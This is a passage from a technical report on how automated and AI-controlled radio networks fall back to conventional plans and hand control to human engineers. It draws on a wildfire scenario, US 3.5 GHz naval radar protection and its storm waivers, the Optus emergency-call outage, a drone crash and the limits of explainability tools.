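Threshold rollback avoided 56% of the deficit from immediate cutover when there was no delay, but less than 2% when the delay was five steps. Blending lost its advantage more slowly. Its deficit was 41.26 at a delay of ten steps and 44.38 at 40 steps, and the latter was still 5.6% better than immediate cutover. In Kumar's data, this remaining benefit appears to come from early in each run. Once the system had settled, blending had no clear advantage at delays of eight steps or more.

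The steps have no physical duration. Five steps would last 2.5 milliseconds if each were a 5G slot, or five minutes if each were one of the minute-by-minute readings at the fire. The model is also a simplified single cell, with one measure of service, one of interference and one control setting. It cannot show how quickly a real network must respond.

The size of the deficits also depends on the candidates, and an operator that rejected the worst ones before activation would have less harm to prevent. The simulation is better evidence that operators should test a fallback together with its delay. In a real network, that delay includes the time for measurement and detection, which Kumar did not vary.

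### Why fallback should work locally

A cell that can start its own fallback does not have to wait for a command, and can recover even when none can reach it. The AI at the fire might run in a distant data centre, connected to the trucks by a microwave link that the fire could destroy. For this reason, the local timeout that Kumar proposes needs no acknowledgement from anyone else, and each node keeps its own non-AI method ready. Release 19 does not give phones this independence, so if a phone's warning or the base station's reply gets lost, an unsuitable AI function can keep running.

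A false command to fall back does limited damage if the conventional method is sound, because the crews lose only the AI's benefit. A false command to switch models could select a bad one, and a false change to paired models could leave them mismatched. Kumar therefore wants protection against forged commands and against old commands that an attacker resends. A local timeout protects against an attacker who blocks a genuine command.

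The timeout should tolerate a few lost messages. Suppose the controller sends each cell a message every second and 1% of these are lost at random. A cell that reverts after one missing message will do so needlessly about every 100 seconds, while a cell that waits for three missing in a row will do so about once every 12 days. Losses at a fire are likely to come in bursts, so engineers need to measure the link before relying on these figures.

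Local fallback can also make cells interfere with one another. If the second cell loses its link and returns to its channel in the fixed plan, a neighbour still under AI control may already be using that channel. Engineers could reserve one channel for fallback and block the AI from using it. Cells that revert would then interfere only with each other, at power levels that engineers can test beforehand. This would leave the AI with one fewer channel during normal operation.

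### How a fallback can fail

A fallback plan can go out of date before it is used. The fixed plan at the fire was made before the crew moved behind the ridge, so reverting to it would improve service in the valley but cut that crew off. Another agency may have since arrived with radios on one of the plan's channels. Software can recalculate each crew's SINR under the fixed plan every few minutes and warn the engineer when the plan would no longer reach every crew.

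Updates can also break a fallback, for example if new software can no longer read the old plan's file. 3GPP's draft on performance requirements covers part of this problem. It calls for tests to account for updates and model switches made after devices are in use.

The AI and its fallback can also fail together. *GURU* reports that the main concern about shared failures in nuclear plants is a software fault common to all identical copies, and that the established defence is to use different designs. An earlier version of the same model, used as the fallback, may share the current version's code and much of its training data. A fixed plan avoids those faults, but it can still depend on the same computer, power supply or antenna as the AI.

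Suppose the AI fails at 1% of fires, and in a fifth of those cases the same cause disables the fallback. In the other cases, the fallback fails one time in ten because of its own faults. The crews then lose both at 0.28% of fires, with shared causes accounting for 0.2 percentage points. Eliminating the fallback's own faults would reduce the total to 0.2%, while halving the shared causes would reduce it to 0.18%. A separate power supply may therefore help more than further work on the plan.

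Testing only the fixed plan's settings would miss faults in the switch to that plan. The operator can test both by starting the AI, cutting its link and checking that every handset reconnects under the fixed plan. The best time to do this is when the temporary cells first go on the air, before the crews depend on them, because a later test may interrupt calls.

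## Automated protection of naval radar in the US 3.5 GHz band

In the United States, commercial networks share the frequencies between 3550 and 3700 MHz with the Navy. When radar appears, software moves the commercial transmitters to other frequencies or silences them without waiting for a person. Most of the radar use comes from aircraft carriers managing flight operations, according to Ericsson's *Using CBRS and haven’t heard about TARDYs3?*, so interference could endanger aircrew. This safeguard has been through power cuts, storms and years of service, which test a fallback in ways that a trial before an incident cannot. The system mostly follows fixed rules, so it is better evidence about automatic protection and human override than about AI.

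### Who shares the band

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates civilian radio in the United States, opened the band to sharing in 2015 as the Citizens Broadband Radio Service (CBRS). The current rules, in eCFR's *Citizens Broadband Radio Service* (2015), rank users in three tiers. The first is incumbents, mainly military radars but also some satellite earth stations. The second is companies that bought priority licences at auction. The third is anyone else with approved equipment, who can use what is left but gets no protection from others in the same tier.

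In *An Analysis of Aggregate CBRS SAS Data*, Boulware and Romaniello report 400,403 active transmitters in the lower two tiers on 1 July 2024. These base stations provide home broadband, private company networks and extra mobile capacity. The three truck-mounted cells at the fire could use the band if engineers re-registered each one after moving it, but the drone could not, because the rules prohibit airborne transmitters.

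Every transmitter needs authorisation from an automated coordinator. Companies such as Google and Federated Wireless run these coordinators with the FCC's approval. Coastal sensors alert the coordinators when they detect radar. According to New America's *CBRS 2.0 Frequently Asked Questions*, about 50 protection areas, in which naval radar may operate, line the coast of the contiguous United States. Each is surrounded by a neighbourhood where commercial transmitters may have to give way to radar.

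### Clearing a channel in 300 seconds

When a ship switches on its radar, the sequence is:

1. A coastal sensor detects the signal and reports it to a coordinator.
2. The coordinator activates the protection area on the affected channels.
3. It tells certain transmitters in the neighbourhood to change channel or stop.
4. Each transmitter must obey within 60 seconds. The phones and other devices it serves must follow within 10 seconds of its instruction.
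5. Within 300 seconds of the sensor's report, the coordinator must confirm that the transmitters have moved or stopped.

The 300 seconds start with the report, so they don't include the time the sensor needs to recognise the radar. If a transmitter uses its full 60 seconds, the coordinator has at most 240 seconds to get the instruction to it. If an engineer had to approve each activation, with the two-minute median response time assumed earlier for vetoes, a quarter of the approvals would come too late.

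An instruction can also get lost, so permission to transmit is temporary. In the industry's protocol, each transmitter regularly sends the coordinator a "heartbeat" message, and the reply includes an expiry time for the permission. A transmitter that receives no new reply must stop once that time has passed. If each permission lasts no more than 240 seconds and the transmitter takes up to 60 more to stop, the channel is clear within 300 seconds even when the instruction never arrives. Similarly, user devices may operate only if they can receive and decode an authorisation from their base station.

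This is a local timeout in everyday use. Its drawback, as expected, is that a transmitter stops transmitting when it loses its link to the coordinator, even if no ship is nearby.

People can activate protection quickly. If someone notifies a coordinator that a federal user is active, the same 300-second limit applies. The President can also order all the transmitters to stop as soon as technically possible. The rules have no equally quick way for an engineer to cancel an activation.

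### Choosing which transmitters must move

Activation affects only some of the transmitters in a neighbourhood. *Spectrum Sharing at 3.5 GHz*, by Caromi, Hale and colleagues at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the calculation that selects them, for which NIST wrote a reference version. The coordinator estimates how much interference all the transmitters together would cause to a radar at each point in the protection area. The Department of Defense requires the 95th percentile of that total not to exceed -144 dBm in a 10 MHz channel. The coordinator prepares in advance a "move list" of the transmitters that would have to leave the channel to meet this limit.

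Ericsson explains that the coordinator starts with the transmitter that contributes most and continues down the ranking until the total is low enough. The limit of -144 dBm is about 4 attowatts (an attowatt is a millionth of a picowatt). If five transmitters contribute 10, 5, 2, 1 and 0.5 attowatts, the total is 18.5. Removing the first leaves 8.5, and removing the second leaves 3.5, which is below the limit, so only those two have to move.

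The real calculation is much larger. For a simulated deployment of 80,000 transmitters near New York, NIST's software drew 2,000 random values for the signal loss on each path. Preparing the list beforehand means that only the messages have to be sent during the 300 seconds.

### Where machine learning is used

The move list is a fixed calculation, and the deadlines and timeouts are fixed rules. Only detection could plausibly depend on machine learning. The FCC requires sensors to detect radar accurately using "approved methodologies", but neither its rules nor its waiver orders state whether any commercial sensor uses a neural network.

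NIST has studied automated detection of naval radar in the 3.5 GHz band. A conventional detector looks for a known waveform, but a sensor may have only partial information about the radar's signal and the surrounding interference. Strong radars in the neighbouring band also leak energy into this one. Caromi and colleagues report that NIST recorded 14,739 spectrograms near naval bases in San Diego and Norfolk and tested 13 algorithms for finding one type of shipborne radar in them. A small three-layer neural network offered the best balance between accuracy and the amount of computation. NIST then used the network to label the recordings as part of this research, which did not involve controlling any transmitters.

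The government's monitoring programme also uses machine learning, again only to sort recordings. In *NASCTN CBRS SEA High-Fidelity Data Products for ML-Based Signal Classification*, Sanders and Schumann (2026) trained a set of decision trees to separate background noise from commercial signals, so that possible radar stands out.

If a commercial sensor did use a neural network, the fixed rules around it would protect the Navy from some of its failures. The rules trigger protection when the sensor reports uncertainty, but if it misses a radar while reporting high confidence, the transmitters keep transmitting.

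### The Guam waiver of April 2026

If a sensor cannot accurately determine whether a federal radar is active, the protection area must activate automatically. A sensor without power cannot determine this, so a storm that knocks out the sensors can shut down working transmitters when people badly need them, even if no ship is there.

On 13 April 2026, with Typhoon Sinlaku approaching Guam, Federated Wireless asked the FCC to suspend the rule for three protection areas around the island. The company warned that power cuts or broken data links could activate these areas. Activation would affect about 2,000 transmitters and could disconnect thousands of customers, including homes, schools, and oil and gas companies. Some customers would rely on the service to track hazards during and after the storm, and others to help restore water and electricity.

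The FCC agreed on 15 April. FCC's *Federated Wireless, Inc. Expedited Request for Emergency Waiver* (2026) let the company treat the three areas as inactive, under five conditions:

1. The waiver applied only while a power or data-link outage kept the sensors from communicating with the coordinator.
2. It ended on 29 April, or earlier if power and data links returned to the sensors.
3. Federated had to confirm the restoration to the FCC, the Department of War and the Navy within three business days.
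4. A request for more time had to list the repairs done and the repairs remaining, and reach the FCC at least three business days before the waiver expired.
5. Federated had to activate the areas immediately if the FCC, the Department of War or the agency that manages federal spectrum told it to.

Under the first condition, a working sensor still triggered protection as usual. The fifth condition assigned officials the job of a sensor that had failed. The FCC did not list the 300-second limit among the suspended provisions, so a coordinator notified of active radar still had to clear the channel within that time. The waiver could not help a transmitter that had lost its own link to the coordinator, because its permission to transmit would still lapse.

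The people at the FCC chose between two safety goals, protecting the Navy's radar and maintaining the islanders' communications, and changed what the software would do if the sensors failed. They did not take over from the software or review individual activations.

The earlier cost rule for alarms, rewritten as odds, shows why that choice needed people. With a blind sensor, activation is the cheaper option when:

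p / (1 - p) > C_false / C_miss

p is the probability that a radar is in use, C_false is the harm from needless silence, and C_miss is the harm from interference with a radar. In NIST's labelled recordings, radar occupied the channel about 29% of the time. At that probability, activation is justified if needless silence would do less than 40% as much harm as interference. If officials know that the ships have left and put p at 1%, that threshold falls to about 1%. A typhoon increases C_false, and the Navy knows where its ships are. The sensors cannot supply either fact, because the rules bar them from connecting to military systems or storing ship movements.

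The order does not show that anyone made this calculation. It gives no estimate of the chance that a ship would be using radar near Guam and describes no assessment by the Navy. Its account of the danger to customers comes from Federated, which had a commercial interest in keeping the transmitters on. The order also does not establish that any sensor failed. The storm made landfall in the Northern Mariana Islands, according to Radio World's *FCC Activates DIRS for Super Typhoon Sinlaku* (2026), although the FCC extended its disaster reporting to Guam on the day it granted the waiver.

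### An exception that keeps recurring

The Guam order cites 15 earlier waivers: three from 2022, two from 2023, eight from 2024 and two from January 2026. In the earliest, the FCC (2022) suspended the sensing requirement in two areas of Puerto Rico hit by Hurricane Fiona. The FCC (2023) did the same for the three Guam areas after Typhoon Mawar. By 2026 the company was requesting waivers before any damage occurred, as with the one the FCC (2026) granted for Winter Storm Fern.

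Two later FCC orders, issued in July 2026 for Tropical Storm Bertha and in September 2026 for Hurricane Lowell, have the same title and five conditions as the April order, with new dates. The September order lists 18 predecessors.

| Storm | Request | Expected landfall | Decision | Transmitters at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinlaku, Guam | 13 April | 14 April | 15 April | about 2,000 |
| Bertha, Gulf coast | 21 July | night of 21 July | 23 July | about 60,000 |
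| Lowell, Hawaii | 4 September | 7 September | 4 September | about 500 |

Two of these three decisions came after the expected landfall. If a sensor had lost power in the meantime, the ordinary rule would have activated protection. In Bertha's case, Federated said this could disconnect millions of customers. The expedited human decisions took up to two days, while the system allows its software five minutes.

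Because the conditions hardly change, the FCC could avoid the delay by writing them into the rules as a standing exception that takes effect when an emergency is officially declared. Deciding each request separately, however, lets officials refuse if ships are operating nearby. A standing exception could keep that protection by letting the Navy block it for a particular area, which is close to what the fifth condition already does.

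### How well the sharing works

The band has operated without reported interference incidents, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *CBRS in 2026* (2026), a summary of a panel discussion. The speaker quoted on this point works for NCTA, the US cable industry association, whose members use the band. The lack of reports could mean that the system works, or that the Navy keeps its problems private or cannot trace interference to its source.

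Secrecy makes independent checks difficult. Coordinators can keep records of federal radar use only as far as separate retention policies allow, though they must keep their other records for at least 60 months. An outside researcher who sees a transmitter stop usually cannot find out whether a ship was nearby.

The Department of Defense therefore asked for its own measurements. NASCTN, a network of federal test laboratories, runs the programme, which Sanders, Romaniello and colleagues (2026) describe in *Citizen’s Broadband Radio Service (CBRS) Sharing Ecosystem Assessment (SEA) Sensor Data Manual*. An early NASCTN plan (2023) included measuring how often the commercial sensors detect radar correctly and how often they raise false alarms. The team later dropped direct validation of the FCC's rules because it did not get the data it expected, according to NIST's *Task 1 Test Plan Consolidated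 Adjudicated Comment Matrix* (2024).

By August 2026 the programme had more than 20 sensor-years of measurements, mainly from around Norfolk and San Diego. It had also run coordinated tests in both harbours, where federal systems set off the protection areas while the team measured the whole response. Sanders and Schumann report that the measurements corroborated the band's response, but they give no response times in their slides. In normal operation, the programme's sensors return to each channel only about every 90 seconds, so they can only roughly time a response against a 300-second limit.

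The interference limit is even harder to check. *NASCTN CBRS Sharing Ecosystem Assessment* (McGillivray, Nguyen and Schumann, 2024) gives the monitoring sensor's own noise as -98 dBm in a 10 MHz channel, 46 dB above the Navy's limit. Antenna gains of 9 to 20 dB recover only part of the difference. The team has to combine its measurements with a model, which it says lacks information such as each transmitter's actual power, its antenna pattern and whether it was on at the time. The raw measurements are public through NIST's *SEA Data*, so other researchers can test the conclusions.

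The available evidence supports only the claims that the automatic response happens and that no one has publicly reported harm to the Navy. It does not include the rate of missed radars, which is the figure most relevant to an AI detector in the same role.

### What activations cost other users

Users who must give way to naval radar can lose much of their transmission time. Chakraborty and Rao, in *On Reliability of CBRS Communications near U.S. Navy Installations in San Diego*, studied the logs of two lowest-tier transmitters from February to April 2023. They estimated that the transmitters had permission to transmit only 45% and 42% of the time, and that regaining permission took 14.95 and 13.65 hours.

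Those times came from a statistical model, because the logs had irregular gaps averaging about two and a half hours. The model's transition probabilities imply even longer outages. The first transmitter lost its permission in 14.9% of time steps, so it kept permission for an average of 1/0.149, or 6.7 steps. To be on the air 45% of the time, it must have been off for an average of 8.3 steps, or about 22 hours. The same calculation for the second transmitter gives about 20 hours. The share of time without permission is therefore more certain than the length of each outage.

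Chakraborty and Rao noticed that the coordinator also suspended the transmitters when they left their channels idle for long periods, so radar did not cause all of that lost time. In NIST's recordings, half of the radar's stays on a channel lasted 20 minutes or less, but the longest 1% lasted more than 60 hours.

Some activations are unnecessary even when every sensor works. A sensor sensitive enough to cover its whole protection area may also detect radar from a ship in the next area or far out at sea. Caromi and colleagues treat sensor placement as a compromise between covering the area and limiting these false alarms. The sensors also need low radio interference to detect distant radar, so nearby transmitters have to operate at reduced power all the time.

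In 2024, after four years of experience, industry and government reduced these burdens without changing the FCC's rules by agreeing on less pessimistic assumptions for the move list. The new calculation accounts for buildings and trees, uses typical signal losses, and no longer assumes that every transmitter always runs at full power. McGillivray and colleagues put this last change at 8 dB, which divides each transmitter's estimated contribution by 6.3. In the example with five transmitters, the total falls from 18.5 to 2.9 attowatts, so none of them has to move.

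For high-power transmitters on tall masts, the neighbourhood of the protection area off Norfolk shrank from 368 km to 80 km. New America's document quotes a government estimate that coordinators could serve about 72 million more people without periodic interruptions, for a total of roughly 240 million. This oversight of the system as a whole probably helped ordinary users more than quicker intervention in individual activations could have, but without figures on interference, it is hard to say how much of the Navy's safety margin it used up.

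### Scheduling by federal users

Sensing is unnecessary if the operator announces when the radar will transmit. About 11 inland military sites already do this, according to Ericsson. Since January 2023 they have used a scheduling system called TARDyS3, in which staff book a protection area on a calendar-like page. A booking can close between 10 and 100 MHz of the band to affected transmitters.

Scheduling avoids false alarms from distant ships and still works when a coastal sensor loses power. Advance notice also gives network operators time to move their customers before the radar starts. But scheduling relies on people to book accurately. If someone forgets to book, the radar has no protection, and if someone books a whole week for an afternoon's test, the transmitters stay off needlessly.

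Secrecy is the main obstacle to using a calendar of radar use on the coast, because the calendar could reveal when a ship will be in the area. The FCC's rules deliberately make the coastal sensors independent of any announcement by the military. The Guam waiver allowed an exception for up to two weeks, with protection during an outage depending on an official telling Federated to activate it. NCTA describes a report on the band that recommended exploring alternatives to coastal sensing. A combined system could normally use sensors and rely on confidential notices from the Navy when the sensors fail. Working transmitters could then stay on through a storm without leaving the radar unprotected.

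The FCC has been considering changes to the band since at least 2024, when NTIA, the agency that manages federal spectrum, commented on its proposals (NTIA, 2024). Telecompetitor reported that 25 organisations wrote to the FCC's chairman in 2025 to oppose prospective changes to the sharing framework. In June 2026, the rules still included the sensing requirement and the 300-second limit. In September, Federated still needed a waiver to keep about 500 transmitters in Hawaii on the air if a hurricane cut the power to its sensors.

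## How control passes to an expert and back

The officials who handled the Guam waiver had two days to make one decision, but the engineer at the fire has only minutes to take over radios that crews are using. The clearest evidence on how such transfers go wrong comes from a telephone outage, a drone crash and flight training, not from AI in radio.

A complete transfer has nine steps:

| Step | Input | Output | Typical failure |
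|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | the trigger and a duty roster | a message to one named engineer | the message goes astray |
| Acknowledge | the engineer's reply | a confirmed owner | everyone assumes someone else replied |
| Hold | a fallback or the present settings | a known, steady state | the hold cuts off a crew |
| Present evidence | logs and measurements | one up-to-date screen | the screen omits the crew in trouble |
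| Transfer authority | a request and a confirmation | one controller | two controllers, or none |
| Diagnose | the evidence and quick tests | a probable cause | the engineer accepts the first plausible cause |
| Act | the cause and the available controls | new settings on the radios | other software reverses the change |
| Check | new readings from every crew | a confirmed or cancelled fix | an average hides one crew |
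| Return control | a tested correction and an approval | the AI back in control | the original fault comes back |

### Reaching someone who will act

Power-grid operators have rules that designate a lead operator in advance, either by area or by escalation to management, according to *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025). Naming two people without dividing the work between them is riskier. *Keeping an Eye on AI* applied its framework to a hiring system with two official overseers and found a risk that neither would feel responsible.

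Calling a deputy as well as the engineer makes a prompt answer more likely. If each answers within three minutes four times out of five, independently of the other, there is only a 4% chance that neither answers in that time. The first to acknowledge should become the owner, and the system should immediately notify the other.

Engineers can acknowledge an alert and still fail to follow it up. On 18 September 2025, a firewall upgrade at the Australian operator Optus blocked emergency calls across several states for almost 14 hours. The news agency AAP reports that 455 of 605 calls failed, and that Optus and its contractor Nokia took 13 hours to understand the problem. According to Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025), which summarises the independent review that Optus commissioned, alerts went off at both companies. Nokia's engineers attributed theirs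 to the upgrade. Optus's engineers opened an incident and asked Nokia whether the upgrade was the cause, but nobody investigated further. Call monitoring used national totals, which hid the regional failure.

The reviewers blamed a lack of care. Surfing Complexity objects that alerts are often ambiguous, and that the reviewers did not find out why the engineers' decisions made sense to the engineers at the time. The objection is fair, because engineers can easily attribute an alert during planned work to the work itself. Requiring a test before anyone closes an alert would be a better remedy than urging more care. With three-quarters of emergency calls failing, a few test calls from the affected states would probably have exposed the fault. At the fire, the engineer can test the service by calling each crew.

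When recipients confirm what they have received, senders can also find out that a message was lost. Optus phoned Telstra's emergency-call team about the outage and promised to email details. iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage* reports that the team said the email had not arrived, and Optus then found a typing error in the address. Without that reply, Optus could have assumed that Telstra had the details.

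### Holding the radios steady and taking control

An automatic fallback or a freeze keeps the settings steady until the engineer gets to a screen, but such a hold can also cause harm. In the Optus outage, the Nokia engineer doing the upgrade doubted the procedure and isolated the firewall as a precaution, but nobody diverted its traffic. The network automatically rerouted ordinary calls but not emergency calls. Engineers therefore have to test a hold with emergency calls before relying on it.

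Transferring control can cause an accident when the two sets of controls don't match. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), from the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes the crash of a Predator B border-patrol drone in Arizona in April 2006. Its ground station had two nearly identical consoles. On whichever console was flying the aircraft, one lever controlled the fuel valve. On the other console, the same lever adjusted the camera and usually sat in the middle, which meant "fuel off" on the flying console.

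A drone pilot's console froze, so the pilot switched to a second one without using the checklist, which required matching the levers first. Changing consoles shut off the drone's fuel. The second console was not displaying engine data, and the system used the same warning tone for every fault. Investigators concluded that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine after a quick diagnosis. The drone crashed within 100 yards of a house, injuring nobody.

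At the fire, the engineer's laptop might still hold the morning's channel plan and send it to every cell when the engineer takes control. The software should load the live settings first and refuse to transfer control while the laptop's settings differ from them. The drone's manufacturer proposed a similar block after the crash, but the NTSB had not received enough detail to judge it.

Pilots who share an aircraft transfer control aloud. The FAA's *Positive Exchange of Flight Controls Program* (1995) attributes numerous accidents to confusion over who was flying, and recommends three statements followed by a visual check. The instructor says "You have the flight controls", the student answers "I have the flight controls", and the instructor repeats the first statement.

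Software can enforce the same rule. Each transfer could create a new control number that every command must carry. Once the engineer takes over, the cells would reject any command with the AI's old number, including one delayed on the way. Instead of the visual check, each cell would report its current controller.

That report has to cover every program that can affect the cell. *Towards xApp Conflict Evaluation with Explainable Machine Learning and Causal Inference* (Sharma, Sun and colleagues, 2025) explains that programs can conflict by changing the same setting, or different settings that affect the same result. If the engineer takes power control from the AI but an energy-saving program can still switch antennas off, the engineer may blame the power setting for the other program's effects. Sharma and colleagues found no standard method for detecting or resolving these conflicts.

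People can conflict in the same way. Google's *Managing Incidents* recommends that only the operations team modify a system during an incident. In its fictional example, a well-meaning colleague makes an uncoordinated change that crashes the remaining servers. Google also requires an outgoing incident commander to stay on the call until the successor firmly accepts the role.

### What the expert must see

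The engineer arrives without having followed the events, so the first screen should need no searching. For the second cell, it might show:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Trigger | valley SINR 7 dB below forecast, confirmed by all four handsets |
| Recent AI actions | second cell raised from 1 watt to 10 watts eight minutes ago |
| Current settings | AI blocked from raising power; all other settings frozen |
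| Affected users | valley crew has rough voice; crew behind the ridge depends on the second cell |
| Available controls | reduce power now; change channel, with a short interruption to calls |
| Time left | 11 minutes to start a fix |

Mussi and colleagues give a way to calculate the last item, which they call the last time to decide:

last time to decide = deadline - time the action takes

Suppose the valley crew will start to withdraw 30 minutes after the fault began and needs clear voice by then. If changing the settings takes five minutes, the engineer must start by minute 25. Slower remedies must start earlier, so the screen should show the latest start time for each remedy and remove any remedy that can no longer work in time.

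The engineer also needs to know what the automatic system will do next. The NTSB found that the drone's pilots did not know what route it would initially fly if it lost its data link. One pilot had entered an altitude for that situation at take-off and did not update it when the drone moved to an area that required a higher one. At the fire, the screen should list who would lose service under the fallback before the engineer chooses it.

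### Finding the cause

A valley SINR of -0.4 dB could come from the second cell's power increase or from a transmitter that the AI has no information about. A brief test can distinguish these causes. In the second row of this table, an unknown transmitter causes 90% of the interference.

| Main source of interference | Valley SINR if the second cell halves its power | If it returns to 1 watt |
|---|---|---|
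| Second cell | 2.2 dB | 7.0 dB |
| Unknown transmitter | -0.2 dB | 0.0 dB |

Assuming the one-minute readings scatter by 2 dB, halving the power gives a clear answer after about ten readings. Returning to 1 watt gives one after about two, but cuts off the crew behind the ridge while those readings are taken.

Explanation software can suggest which test to run first. A common method, feature attribution, assigns each input a share of the model's output. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (2026) describes EXPLORA, a tool that links an AI's resource decisions to the network conditions behind them and uses those links to find and replace actions that degrade performance.

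The best-known attribution method, SHAP, uses Shapley values from game theory. It adds the inputs in every possible order and averages the change that each one makes. Suppose the second cell's tenfold increase and a new signal from a public mast each bring 1 picowatt of interference to the valley, and together lower its SINR from 7.0 to -3.2 dB. Measured against the earlier conditions, the shares are:

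| Order | Loss from the second cell | Loss from the mast |
|---|---|---|
| Second cell first | 7.4 dB | 2.8 dB |
| Mast first | 2.4 dB | 7.8 dB |
| Average | 4.9 dB | 5.3 dB |

These shares correctly identify two sources, but they don't measure how much a remedy would help. Undoing the power increase would recover only 2.4 dB, half of the second cell's share, because the mast would still interfere. Attribution also describes the model rather than the radio environment, so the mast can't receive a share if the model has no input for it.

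Sharma and colleagues likewise warn that attribution finds correlations, and that confirming a cause takes a separate analysis. They simulated one base station and one phone 1,000 times with random settings. Transmit power dominated the SHAP scores for data speed so heavily that it masked bandwidth, which engineers would expect to matter. Using causal analysis, they estimated that each extra decibel of power reduced the block error rate by about 1.8 percentage points. With only one phone, the simulation could not include the harm extra power does to users in a neighbouring cell, which is the problem in the valley.

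The scores can also be unstable or wrong. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the inputs are strongly correlated, such as a crew's distance and signal strength. When two such inputs had equal effects, their order in the ranking flipped between trained models about half the time. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) constructs models in which SHAP gives a score of zero to an input that affects the result. An engineer who used the scores to rule out causes could discard the real one.

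Methods for explaining AI models vary widely in speed. Soundrarajan, Fiandrino and colleagues (2025) note in *On AI Verification in Open RAN* that SHAP can take several hours to explain a model's overall behaviour. *XAI-on-RAN* (2025) presents an application that interprets other applications' individual outputs in real time, which is more useful during a fire.

Soundrarajan and colleagues propose a quick consistency check instead. Their AI divided radio resources among three classes of service every 250 milliseconds, and a decision tree predicted each user's class from that user's measurements. A wrong prediction could mean the AI was treating the user inappropriately. The tree was right 82% of the time for one AI agent and 91% for another. Both results came from emulated data, which was partly synthetic for the first agent. At 82%, the tree is wrong too often for a single error to prove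 much, but a sudden rise in errors would be worth investigating.

Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for the UK's nuclear regulator, recommends analysing the whole system before the AI component. Following that order, the engineer would check the antenna, the handsets and the data link before using the available minutes to examine the model.

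### Who can decide what

The engineer may find the cause and have no authority to remove it. The decisions at the fire belong to different people:

| Decision | Network engineer | Regulator's interference investigator | Emergency commander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a temporary cell's settings | decides | advises on interference to others | sets priorities among crews |
| Turn off another company's transmitter | asks the company | gathers evidence for an official order | states the danger to life |
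| Accept a loss of coverage | predicts who will lose service | has no role | decides |

The process in the middle row can be slow, as US rules for one public-safety band show. Under FCC's *Interference resolution procedures before, during and after band reconfiguration* (2014), a fire service that suffers interference at 800 MHz notifies the cellular-type operators with sites within 1,524 metres, giving the place, time and severity of the interference and a single contact. The operators have 24 hours to respond, and 48 hours to complete an analysis and begin corrective action. The company causing the interference chooses the remedy.

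When there is a clear and imminent danger to life or property, a faster route requires the company to stop the transmissions immediately. But an officer or executive of the public-safety organisation must first make a formal written statement, serve it on the company by hand or receipted fax, and get an FCC official's approval. A contractor cannot make the statement, so an engineer employed by the network operator could only supply the evidence. The fire service could draft a template for the statement in advance. It could also keep the mobile operators' emergency numbers, because a voluntary shutdown by phone is likely to be much quicker.

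The AI may also have broken the terms of the operator's licence, for example by exceeding its permitted power. The FCC's *47 C.F.R. § 22.352* requires a public mobile operator that causes interference in this way to stop transmitting until it complies, except for transmissions needed for the immediate safety of life or property. The engineer therefore has to separate the crews' calls from other traffic before shutting anything down.

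The commander's authority matters most when every option hurts someone, as in this case. The engineer can predict who would lose service but does not know, as the commander does, which crew is about to move or has another way to communicate. The commander should also approve the two-minute test at 1 watt.

### A 34-minute budget

These times for the fire are illustrative:

| Stage | Minutes | Running total | What preparation can do |
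|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 10 | 10 | speed up handset reports, or accept more false alarms |
| Notification | 1 | 11 | very little |
| Acknowledgement | 3 | 14 | free the engineer from other duties; call a deputy |
| Diagnosis | 15 | 29 | prepare the screen, quick tests and a list of known faults |
| Action | 5 | 34 | load and test alternative plans beforehand |

The CUSUM detector needed about ten minutes to detect a lasting error of 2 dB. A sudden loss of 7 dB would trigger it in two or three minutes and shorten the total time to about 27 minutes.

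Halving the diagnosis time saves seven and a half minutes, while halving the acknowledgement time saves only one and a half. If preparation cut acknowledgement to one minute, diagnosis to six and action to one, the total would be 19 minutes, and detection would take more than half of that.

In the original budget, the engineer acknowledges the alert at minute 14. The fix must start by minute 25 to help the withdrawing crew, so the engineer has 11 minutes for a diagnosis that takes 15. The engineer and the commander should therefore agree beforehand on a default action for when time runs out, such as moving the second cell to a reserved channel.

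Something must control the radios throughout. If the fixed plan takes over at minute 10, the valley returns to 7 dB, but the crew behind the ridge has no signal for the remaining 24 minutes. If the system holds the power constant and sends the valley's voice traffic at the slowest rate, both crews may keep basic contact. The second option looks better here, although it would fail if the interference grew.

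The 34 minutes end when the new settings reach the radios. The engineer then needs several more readings and a voice call to each crew to confirm that the change worked.

### Returning control to the AI

A few good readings under the engineer's settings don't show that the AI is fit to resume. Four conditions should come first.

The engineer must identify the cause of the failure before the AI resumes control. If the cause was a damaged antenna, the AI may need no correction. If nobody can explain the failure, the AI should stay off for the rest of the fire, because the same conditions could recur.

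Someone must also have tested the correction. Soundrarajan and colleagues suggest updating, withdrawing or replacing a model that fails verification, or referring it to a human operator. They note that engineers can try out the verification process in a testbed or a digital twin (a detailed simulation of the network). In the fire example, the test should replay both ordinary readings and those that led to the failure.

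The third condition is a parallel trial, in which the AI makes forecasts while the engineer keeps control. Suppose the AI passes if its average shortfall is below 1 dB. With independent readings that scatter by 2 dB, a model that still has a lasting 2 dB error would pass a ten-minute trial about 6% of the time and a 30-minute trial about 0.3%. Even the longer trial tests forecasts only under the engineer's settings. The AI should therefore first resume control of one cell, with small power changes, before it controls all four.

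Finally, a named engineer must approve the return of control to the AI, after the commander confirms that no crew is making a dangerous move. During an incident, Google assigns someone to track how a system differs from its normal state, so that the team can undo temporary changes afterwards. The engineer needs a similar list, because a forgotten power limit could make the restored AI fail again. The AI must also load the live settings before it sends a command, or it could repeat the drone pilot's mistake when it takes back control.

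## How well experts perform when they take over

The 34-minute budget for the fire depends on the engineer answering the alert, understanding the screen and still being able to plan channels by hand. These conditions become less likely to hold the longer an AI has been doing the work. Experiments in which radio engineers take over from an AI are hard to find, so most of the evidence comes from laboratories, cockpits, cars, hospitals and official reports on telephone networks.

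### Attention, awareness and skill

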